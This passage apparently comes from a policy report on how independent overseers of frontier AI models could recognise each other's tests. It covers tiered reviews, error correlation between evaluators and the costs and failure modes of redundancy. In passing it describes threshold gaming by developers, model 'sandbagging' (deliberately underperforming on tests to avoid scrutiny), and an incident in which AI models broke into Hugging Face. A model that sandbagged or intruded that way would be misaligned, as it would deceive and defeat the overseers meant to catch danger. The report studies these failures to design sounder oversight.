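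Overriding these three laws would eliminate fewer independent checks than it might seem. None of them requires state officials to test models, and all three require similar documents, so their overseers would probably miss many of the same dangers. The Illinois audit is the main exception, and the draft act would replace it with audits twice a year, at least until the federal requirement expired. The greater loss would be the states' ability to add a different kind of check later, especially if the federal overseer turned out to be weak.

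A federal minimum combined with recognition by the states would probably be a better compromise. Every resident would have some protection, and a developer could use one federal audit in several states. If the federal rules became weaker, states could stop accepting them. Developers would have less certainty than under full preemption, but they would avoid most of the repeated work.

### Conditions for safe recognition

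Before an overseer accepts another's results, it has to establish that their standards are comparable, though they need not be identical. The original drug agreement, *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices*, treated two systems as equivalent if inspections under each gave adequate information, even if their procedures differed. AI institutes could likewise agree on which details of a test to record while continuing to choose different tasks.

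Written standards don't show how well a body works, so overseers also need to inspect each other. AI institutes could sit in on each other's evaluations, as the FDA sat in on European audits, or give each other models with planted flaws and count how many each one finds. They would have to repeat these checks often, because an AI evaluator's staff and methods may change much faster than a drug inspectorate's. The revised drug agreement, EUR-Lex's *United States — European Union amended sectoral annex for pharmaceutical good manufacturing practices* (2017), also provides for reassessment.

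An overseer that accepts another body's result should keep the right to reopen it without anyone else's permission. EMA states that both sides of the drug agreement may exceptionally inspect in each other's territory at any time. *Why does the FDA inspect in EU despite the MRA?* traces this partly to a clause that leaves each side some discretion. For AI, the developer would have to keep the tested version and the evaluator would have to keep its records, because the right would be useless without both. An overseer might use the right after an incident or when another evaluator reports a conflicting result. It should also reopen a few cases without a specific reason, because otherwise it would learn about its partner's mistakes only after they had caused trouble.

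Finally, an overseer must be able to withdraw recognition. California must revoke its designation of a federal reporting rule that no longer qualifies. The procedures for suspending an IVO under SB 813 must take account of failings such as conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. To correct past mistakes, overseers would also need a list of the decisions that had relied on the discredited body, so that they knew which systems to test again. Governments may hesitate to offend an ally by declaring its institute unreliable. If recognition expired every year or two unless both sides renewed it, a government could end it without making an accusation.

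## Tiered review: one standard check and further checks for some systems

An overseer that accepts another body's results can reopen a few cases to find out what that body missed. Tiered review extends this idea to oversight as a whole by giving every system one standard check and only some a further independent check. How much protection this preserves depends on how well overseers choose the systems that get the further check.

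### Risk, chance and disputes

A system can be given a further check because its assessed risk is high, because it was drawn at random, or because of a dispute or anomaly. Kalkar and colleagues propose similar triggers for re-examining the work of IVOs, with an oversight body reviewing high-consequence evaluations, a random selection, and any that have drawn credible complaints.

If a regulator selects systems by assessed risk, the second overseer checks those where a mistake would do the most harm. The regulator might pick models that score high on hacking tests or that can act for long periods without supervision. But this method can miss systems whose dangers nobody has thought to assess.

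Choosing systems for further checks by a fair random draw means that developers can't arrange to avoid them. The draw can also reveal dangers that nobody suspected, and it shows how common they are. In 2015 James Doty, then chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, asked whether some random selection would give a better idea of how widespread bad audits were (Whitehouse, 2015).

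Disputes and anomalies provide information that the standard check didn't. For example, METR's inconclusive estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would have been a good reason to bring in an evaluator with different tasks. But overseers who share a blind spot won't disagree about it, and an incident may reveal a danger only after it has caused harm.

### The riskiest 20%

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 systems are dangerous. The standard check misses ten of them, and a second overseer that reviewed all 1,000 systems would catch four of those ten.

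Now suppose a screen sends the second overseer only the riskiest 200 systems, and these include 40 of the 50 dangerous ones. If the standard check is equally likely to miss a dangerous system in either group, the second overseer catches 3.2 more dangerous systems on average, or one for about every 63 reviews. That is 80% of the benefit of reviewing all 1,000 systems, for 20% of the reviews. Reviewing the other 800 systems too would take 1,000 reviews for each further dangerous system caught.

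Developers also face fewer false alarms, because the second overseer would wrongly stop about seven acceptable systems that the first had passed, instead of about 43. The saving in money is less certain, because the screen costs something and risky systems may take longer to review. If they took twice as long as the average system, the second overseer would cost 40% as much as it would if it reviewed every system, rather than 20%.

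The bigger problem is that the screen and the standard check may fail on the same systems. The easiest way to assess a system's risk is to look at its results on the standard check, so a system whose danger the check misses will probably look low-risk. In the worst case, the screen leaves out the same ten dangerous systems that the check misses. The second overseer then does 200 reviews and catches nothing new, even if it has excellent methods and completely different staff, because it never reviews those ten systems.

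A screen should therefore use information that the standard check ignores, such as what tools the system will have and how many people will use it. Even so, the worst cases may be hard to predict. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, a study in *Management Science*, found no association between the audits the PCAOB appeared to have selected for inspection and later corrections to companies' accounts. This is weak evidence against the PCAOB's screen, since the researchers had to infer which audits it had selected.

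### Measuring what the screen misses

A small random sample of the low-risk group can be used to estimate what share of dangerous systems the screen misses. Suppose the second overseer reviews 80 of the 800 low-risk systems and finds one that is dangerous. The best estimate for the whole group is then ten. If the high-risk group contains 40 dangerous systems, the screen misses about ten out of 50, or 20%. Both overseers will overlook some dangerous systems, so the totals may be too low, but the 20% estimate still holds if they overlook the same share in both groups.

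One sample is only a rough guide. If the low-risk group contains ten dangerous systems, a sample of 80 has about a 35% chance of including none of them. Over five similar years, with one such sample each year, the chance that none of the samples includes a dangerous system is below 1%.

Frontier developers release far fewer than 1,000 systems a year, and a 10% sample of 30 models would be just three. Sampling individual test results would be more informative. For example, an overseer could rerun 50 of the 519 evaluations in the system cards mentioned earlier. This would show how often developers' tests go wrong, but it wouldn't reveal which tests they forgot to run.

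Random selection also affects how carefully people work on the cases that look safe. In *Costs and Benefits of a Risk-based PCAOB Inspection Regime*, Christensen, Newton and Wilkins (2024) found potential benefits and costs in selecting audits mainly by risk. Auditors spend more time and do better work on audits they expect the PCAOB to inspect, but some offices seem to face a trade-off, presumably at the expense of other clients. Niccum (2024) reports in *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model* that the PCAOB chose about 20% of its inspections at random until 2019, and nearly 40% in 2021 and 2022.

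### Deeper checks or more checkers

Tiers can also differ in the depth of the check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, and at each higher level the auditor examines more and takes less on trust.

| Level | What auditors examine | Access | Time | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | One system and the decisions behind it | Several versions of the model, with some safeguards off; company statements; a few interviews | A few weeks to a few months | All frontier AI, as a minimum |
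| 2 (moderate) | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; incident records; interviews in several departments | Months | The most advanced companies, as a near-term goal |
| 3 (high) | Any system, process or decision in the company | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; relevant internal messages | Several years | Pilots at leading companies |
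| 4 (very high) | The whole company and its hardware, including signs of deliberate deception | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice | Continuous | Later pilots at leading companies |

Brundage and colleagues use "the most advanced" to mean, roughly, companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They leave open who should eventually have to meet the top two levels, but suggest that the fourth level might be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

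The levels measure the depth of an audit, so hiring more auditors doesn't by itself raise the level. A single firm can carry out a second-level audit, with subcontractors if necessary, although the top two levels call for several auditors or teams. A second-level audit costs about $1 million. A developer could buy two or three first-level audits for that money, but all of those auditors would take the company's statements largely at face value. If 10% of dangers show up only in records that none of them are allowed to see, they will miss at least that 10%, however many auditors the developer hires.

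Even in a deeper audit, a single auditor with excellent access may choose a poor test. If the screen flags a system and the first auditor probably couldn't see enough, the system needs a deeper audit. If that auditor saw enough but probably used doubtful methods, a second auditor would be more useful.

### Repeating an audit and inspecting the auditor

The most thorough way to check an audit is re-performance, in which a second auditor repeats the work with the same access. Brundage and colleagues suggest it as one method for an "auditor of auditors", a body modelled on the PCAOB that would set standards, accredit AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They also want auditors to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work.

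The PCAOB uses a cheaper method. Every year it inspects the firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors choose which audits to review and which parts of them, and the firm can't influence the choice. They read the auditors' working papers and interview the staff. If they suspect a serious gap in the evidence, the firm can respond in writing before the PCAOB decides whether to report it.

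The inspectors have no direct access to the audited company's books or managers, so they can spot an auditor's weak conclusions more easily than they can find what the auditor never saw. The same limit applies to an overseer that judges another's test data. An AI inspector could get some of the benefit of re-performance by rerunning a few of the auditor's tests, if the developer still had the version that was tested.

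### Did inspection improve financial audits?

According to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026), the PCAOB reviewed parts of 780 audits at 143 firms in 2025, and the share with serious deficiencies fell from 38% the year before to 23%. At the four largest American firms, it fell from 20% to 8%. A deficiency means that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion, not necessarily that the company's accounts were wrong.

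Either better audits or more lenient inspectors would produce this pattern. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the drop at the four largest firms at 1 in 14,000. It also points out that the government had recently replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff, and that firms can challenge draft findings in private. The suspicion that inspectors became more lenient is reasonable but unproven. General leniency would explain the whole pattern, but favouritism towards the biggest firms would not, because the rate also fell from 52% to 18% at other American firms that have annual inspections. In October the PCAOB's chairman said it was still trying to identify the causes.

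Evidence that doesn't rely on the inspectors' own scores is more useful. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) found that auditors issued more unfavourable opinions on companies' internal controls after inspectors reported more deficiencies in audits of those controls. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* describes research by Aobdia, who found that when inspectors criticized one audit, auditors also worked longer on uninspected audits in the same office or under the same partner.

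Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors, which allows a comparison between countries. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* found better audits where the PCAOB could inspect, though those countries may differ in other ways. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after public oversight began. This shows that investors trusted the news more, but not necessarily that audits improved.

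However, DeFond and Lennox note in the published version of their study that earlier research had generally found little sign that inspections improved American audits. On balance, inspection probably makes auditors more careful. AI auditors might respond similarly, but their inspectors would have a harder job because AI auditing, unlike financial auditing, has no settled standards for what counts as enough evidence.

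### A panel for contested findings

Kalkar and colleagues propose a "skilled IVO panel" for disputes that the original evaluator and the company can't resolve. It would consist of one or more designated IVOs that had no part in the original evaluation. The administrator of the pooled fund would select the panel and pay it from the fund's protected reserve. The money would be released when there is documented evidence or signs of risk.

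The panel would see only the parts of the record relevant to the dispute, and could give an opinion or carry out an additional assessment. Disputes about access to information would go to a separate arbitrator with binding powers. Unresolved issues would stay visible in the record, so a company couldn't hide a finding by contesting it.

A panel that heard only companies' appeals would mostly correct false alarms, because a company has no reason to contest a mistaken pass. It could also let more dangerous systems through. Suppose an evaluator catches 80% of dangerous systems, every company appeals, and the panel wrongly overturns 10% of the valid objections. The share of dangerous systems that get through then rises from 20% to 28%. The reserve would do more good if complaints from staff or conflicting results from other evaluators could also release it. With so few experts available, it may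 be hard to find panel members who don't work closely with the original evaluator.

### Staying below the threshold

Developers may try to avoid a further check by keeping their systems just below the threshold that triggers it. They could choose the version with the lowest risk score, or split a large change into small ones. Suppose any update that raises a model's success rate on a dangerous task by more than 5% triggers a review. Ten updates of 2% each would raise the rate by about 22% without triggering a review. Overseers can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version they fully reviewed, not with the previous update.

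Brundage and colleagues warn of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test and so stays below a safety threshold. The developer might not notice, and a screen that relied on the test score would not select the model for further checks.

Internal inspections at audit firms provide some evidence of how people respond to predictable checks. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that teams concentrated their effort on the audits that their firm's inspectors later selected. After a good rating, they returned to their earlier level of effort. The extra work seemed to improve the companies' financial reports in the inspection year, so predictable checks can help, but their effect may not last.

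A sharp threshold gives developers a strong incentive to lower their risk scores slightly, because a tiny difference decides whether they face a review. Overseers could instead let the chance of review rise gradually with assessed risk, for example from 10% for the safest systems to 100% for the riskiest. A developer would then gain little from a slightly lower score, and any system might still be reviewed.

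### When the model changes before the review ends

A model can change faster than any trigger can prompt a new check. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, since even a new tool or a weaker filter can make a system more dangerous. They would match the timing of checks to the speed of change, with auditors examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and using automated monitoring for what changes fastest. An audit's findings would lapse when a material change undermined them, but there is no agreement on how large that change must be.

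If a company updated its system every two weeks and a full review took four weeks, reviewing all 26 updates in a year would take 104 weeks of work. An automated screen that sent a fifth of the updates to full review would cut this to about 21 weeks. However, the company would have made two more updates by the end of each review. Automated monitoring also detects only the kinds of change it is set up to detect.

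For a model that runs on the company's own servers, overseers could let a small update go ahead during the review if the company can quickly reverse it. But if anyone can download a model's weights, the company can't recall the copies, so any further check has to come before release.

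## When a further independent overseer is worth its price

Sending only some systems to a second overseer reduces the expense, but a government still has to decide whether to have one at all. A second overseer is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs its fees, the work it creates and the harm its mistakes cause. A short formula can compare these, though several of its inputs are little better than guesses.

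### The break-even test

Suppose one overseer already checks every system, and a government is considering a second that could also stop a release. Both have a miss rate of m and a false-alarm rate of f, and their errors have correlation ρ. By the earlier formulas, the second overseer alone catches a share m(1 − m)(1 − ρ) of dangerous systems and alone objects to a share f(1 − f)(1 − ρ) of acceptable ones.

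Let q be the chance that a system is dangerous, H the harm averted by stopping a dangerous system, D the loss from wrongly delaying an acceptable one, and C the direct expense of the second overseer, including the developer's staff time. The average gain per system is then

gain = q·m(1 − m)(1 − ρ)·H − (1 − q)·f(1 − f)(1 − ρ)·D − C

The following figures are invented. One system in a hundred is dangerous (q = 1%), m is 0.2 and f is 0.1. Stopping a dangerous system prevents $10 billion of harm. A wrongful delay costs $50 million, which is about two and a half weeks of revenue for a model that brings in $1 billion a year. The second overseer costs $3 million per system.

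| Error correlation | Harm averted | Cost of false alarms | Direct expense | Gain per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | $16.0 million | $4.5 million | $3 million | $8.5 million |
| ρ = 0.5 | $8.0 million | $2.2 million | $3 million | $2.8 million |
| ρ = 0.74 | $4.2 million | $1.2 million | $3 million | About zero |
| ρ = 0.9 | $1.6 million | $0.4 million | $3 million | −$1.8 million |

Lower correlation averts more harm but also causes more false alarms, so it helps only if the extra harm averted outweighs the extra false alarms. With these figures, it helps when more than about 0.28% of systems are dangerous. Below that, a second overseer with very different methods would do more damage than one that copied the first.

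Even if one additional overseer passes the test, the next may not. Based on the table of combination rules, a third overseer at ρ = 0.5 would avert another $1.6 million of harm per system, but the additional false alarms would cost $2 million. Adding it would therefore cause a net loss even without a fee.

### Which numbers matter most

The next table shows how far each input could change, with the others held fixed and ρ at 0.5, before the second overseer stopped being worthwhile.

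| Input | Value in the example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a system is dangerous (q) | 1% | 0.65% |
| Harm averted (H) | $10 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Miss rate of each overseer (m) | 20% | 12% |
| Direct expense (C) | $3 million | $5.8 million |
| Loss from a wrongful delay (D) | $50 million | $112 million |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 10% | 28% |

The result depends most on q and H, because either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If one of them were a tenth as large, the gain of $2.8 million would become a loss of about $4.4 million. If it were ten times as large, the gain would be about $75 million. Changing ρ from 0 to 1 moves the result only from a gain of $8.5 million to a loss of $3 million.

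Experience so far can't determine q. If 100 systems had been released and none had proved dangerous, q could still be 1%, which would produce that result 37% of the time. A q of 3% would produce it about 5% of the time. Estimates of H are no more certain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the expected harm from different ways of releasing a model that is good at hacking, and concludes that for the most advanced models, only internal use is clearly within the acceptable range. But its inputs are assumptions about possible scenarios, and it calls for replacing them with estimates based on historical data.

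A government doesn't need to know q exactly, because the gain is proportional to q. If 0.1% and 10% seem equally likely, it should use the average, about 5%, which makes the second overseer clearly worthwhile. But this reasoning would justify almost any expense if the imagined catastrophe were large enough, so it is more useful to compare the second overseer with other ways of spending the same money on safety.

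The direct expense is easier to estimate, though it can vary a lot. Albergotti (2026) reports in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that METR's investigation of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, which OpenAI paid for. That figure covers a single incident and excludes staff costs.

### What is known about ρ

Nobody has measured ρ for two organizations that evaluate frontier models, but researchers have measured it for AI systems that judge the same claims. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 downloadable language models on five datasets of true and false claims, using both the models' answers and "probes", simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for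 two from different families. With another kind, it was 0.42 and 0.35.

These correlations are well below the break-even value of 0.74. But choosing models from different families made little difference to shared mistakes. The share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first kind of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. Accuracy mattered more. Probes shared fewer mistakes than the models' written answers (9.1% against 13.3%) because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated.

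The same is true of the overseers in the example. Lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0.25 would reduce the share of dangerous systems that both miss from 12% to 8%. Keeping ρ at 0.5 and hiring a second overseer with a miss rate of 10% would achieve the same reduction. A government that chose an unusual but careless evaluator to lower ρ could easily end up worse off.

The more accurate overseers are, the harder it may also be to find ones that make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

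*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) converts the correlation between auditors, ρ, into an effective number of independent opinions, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of auditors. At ρ = 0.5, nine auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above two. Gorbett and colleagues cite a similar result for a real panel, in which nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Under the formula, that implies a ρ of about 0.44.

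*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes testing doctors and medical AI on the same cases with known answers to see how far their errors overlap, and notes that current reporting standards don't seem to require such comparisons. Known answers may not always be necessary. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one mistake. The method can't detect the error when an overseer accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so it gives only a minimum for shared error.

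### Landau and Sagan on redundancy

Public administrators have argued about deliberate duplication for decades. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended it in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The article begins with an emergency landing in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a faulty rudder. Landau believed government could benefit from similar backups, whereas administrators usually saw overlap between agencies as waste.

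Landau relied on the mathematician John von Neumann's result that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. According to passages quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". If a car's brakes fail 10% of the time, a second independent set reduces the chance of having no brakes to 1%, and a third to 0.1%.

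Duplication can also reveal mistakes that a single organization wouldn't notice. Acquisition Talk gives the example of rocket launches. The US Defense Department was paying more than $400 million per launch on average before SpaceX showed that a launch could cost less than $100 million. Similarly, an AI evaluator may not know that its tests are weak until another evaluator finds something it missed.

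The reliability argument depends on overseers failing independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a computer program failed together far more often than independence would predict. NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* explains that no amount of redundancy can reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of an event that disables every component.

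Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, went further and argued that redundancy can make a system less safe. The article is about guards at nuclear facilities, but the three mechanisms it describes apply more widely. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces the main passages.

An additional component can itself cause a disaster. In Sagan's example, 40% of aircraft engine failures also destroy the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. Suppose each engine fails on 1% of flights and any one engine can keep the aircraft in the air. An aircraft with one engine would then crash on 1% of flights, one with two engines on 0.8% and one with three on 1.2%. Additional AI evaluators create a similar hazard when they test models with the safeguards off. In the break-even example, a 0.1% chance that the second overseer's own tests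 caused $2.8 billion of harm would cancel its whole gain.

Sagan also describes "social shirking", in which people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. The break-even formula leaves this out, since it treats the first overseer as working just as hard once a second exists. If both overseers relaxed a little and their miss rates rose from 20% to about 24%, the $2.8 million gain would disappear. If only the first relaxed, its miss rate would have to rise to about 29% to have the same effect.

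Finally, people may take more risks because they trust the backup. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals, called O-rings, in each critical joint. The night before its January 1986 launch, four managers at the company that built the boosters withdrew their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold weakened both seals, and the shuttle was destroyed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by cutting its own tests because two outsiders will check the model later. If this raised the share of dangerous systems from 1% to about 1.23%, the second overseer would again bring no net gain.

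Sagan's argument shows that these effects are possible but does not show that they are large. In the shirking model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards together are 84% effective, five are 56% effective, and six are useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result depends on subtracting a fixed amount for each new guard. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, five guards together are about 92% effective. With a multiplier of 0.95, their combined effectiveness rises to almost 100% and stays there as many more guards are added.

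No public data showed which curve was right, so Bunn suggested taking measurements in exercises with mock attackers. AI overseers could run a similar experiment. They could test models with planted dangers, sometimes after being told that another overseer would check the same model, and see whether knowing this made them less thorough.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. When attackers could infiltrate the guard force, enlarging it reduced security, and shirking made the problem worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself but made the system more vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation used Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows how the mechanisms could interact rather than how common they are. Shirking seems the most plausible of the three for AI oversight, because overseers are short of time. An evaluator that knows a second team will test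 for biological risks has a reason to work on something else.

### Joint audits

Pairing two firms is an old practice in financial auditing. In a joint audit, the firms divide the work, review each other's parts and sign one report for which both are liable. Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues (2013) distinguish this from a double audit, in which each firm does all the work. Their review, *Joint Audit*, found limited evidence that joint audits were better than audits by one firm, and some evidence that they cost more.

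Denmark required listed and state-owned companies to have two auditors from 1930 until 2004. It dropped the rule because of the cost and because a single auditor might see the company as a whole. The law had not specified how to divide the work, and one firm often billed more than 80% of the fees. France has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966. A report in 1993 found that at 20 of the 100 largest French companies, both auditors belonged to the same network. The profession then banned such pairs.

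Studies of Denmark and a comparison of France with Germany found no improvement in the quality of companies' accounts from using two auditors. In Sweden, companies that voluntarily hired two auditors did have more cautious accounts and better credit ratings, but this may be because well-run companies are more willing to pay for a second auditor.

More recent evidence is more favourable. In *Mandated joint audits*, Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026) found in a large sample of European companies that French companies, which must have two auditors, paid higher fees but had lower audit risk (the risk that auditors approve accounts containing serious errors). They attribute the higher fees to more work and better audits. France differs from other countries in many ways, so the two-auditor rule may not explain the whole difference.

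Shirking could explain why earlier studies found so little benefit. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) presents a theoretical model in which a big audit firm paired with a small one can produce less precise evidence than the big firm alone, because each relies on the other's efforts, while two big firms produce evidence exactly as precise as one. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) criticizes earlier work on duplicate agencies for treating their behaviour as fixed, and its model also lets the agencies choose how hard to work.

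Joint audits are a poor test of the second overseer in the break-even example, who repeats all the work, reaches a separate verdict and can stop a release. They are closer to the "dream teams" that would combine several organizations in one AI audit. For those teams, the French and Danish experience suggests making each member responsible for enough of the work and checking that the members are really separate.

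### One strong overseer or several

The best argument for a single overseer is that the money for a second could be used to improve the first. In the example, spending the $3 million on the first overseer would be just as good as adding a second if it lowered the first overseer's miss rate from 20% to about 14% without causing more false alarms. A single overseer is also clearly responsible for its mistakes and can't count on another to catch them. It can also keep rare experts together, whereas splitting them between two overseers could leave two weak teams.

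Adding overseers also makes coordination harder. In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, Doran describes the dominant academic view that governments should minimize overlap between agencies, although some scholars defend it as a backup when the stakes are high. More than a dozen US agencies share responsibility for food safety. Doran attributes such overlap mainly to congressional committees protecting their own territory, not to a deliberate choice. If AI overseers multiply in the same way, they will not have been chosen for failing in different ways.

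The best argument for several overseers is that a single one may stop working, and recent events at CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI) make this a practical concern. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported, citing two former officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

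The centre was already in a weak position. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer ties could bring the centre more attention and money. The Associated Press story gives no example of an altered finding, but that is only mildly reassuring because outsiders can't easily check the work of a centre that doesn't publish.

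Even a small risk of this kind makes a second overseer considerably more valuable. If the first overseer has the same 5% risk of failing as in the earlier example of splitting a strong body, and the second is unaffected, the gain from adding the second at ρ = 0.5 rises from $2.8 million to about $6.2 million. At ρ = 0.9, a loss of $1.8 million becomes a gain of about the same size.

A second overseer provides this insurance only if the same officials can't silence both. An IVO that CAISSI licensed would be less exposed to White House pressure than the centre, but it could still lose its licence. Britain's AI Security Institute would be a safer backup in this respect, though it couldn't stop an American release.

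Supporters of IVOs have not settled how many there should be. Fathom leaves open whether there should be a single IVO or a competitive market, but thinks competition suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. That seems right, because a second compulsory overseer is useful for its different judgement, which it can provide without competing for customers.

### When to add another

A further overseer is easiest to justify when the possible harm is severe and irreversible. If a company could withdraw a dangerous model in time to prevent half of the damage, stopping its release would avert only $5 billion of harm instead of $10 billion. Adding a second overseer would then cost about $1.2 million more per system than it saved. The case for one is stronger when anyone can download a model's weights, because the company cannot withdraw copies that others already have.

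A second overseer is also more worthwhile when it concentrates on risky systems. With the screen described earlier, 4% of the systems in the riskiest fifth would be dangerous, and a second overseer would gain about $27 million per system. Among the rest, only 0.25% would be dangerous, and it would lose about $3.2 million per system, apart from the random checks needed to test the screen.

The new overseer should use different methods and be competent with them. Another AI system that reads the same material may not be different enough. When scientists assessed AI reviews of research papers for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a second or third AI reviewer often added little to the first. A government could test a candidate before committing to it by giving it some cases that the existing overseer had missed. A candidate that missed nearly all of them would add little,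 even if it had a good record elsewhere.

An overseer also needs the power to stop a release, or a good chance of persuading someone who has it. In the example, a second overseer with only an advisory role would be worthwhile if the developer or regulator acted on more than about 52% of its objections. Publishing its findings might achieve that, but a developer under pressure to release a model would have a reason to ignore them.

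Finally, the developer must not be able to choose between the two verdicts. If approval from either overseer were enough, adding the second would cause an average loss of about $8.8 million per system, even after accounting for fewer false alarms.
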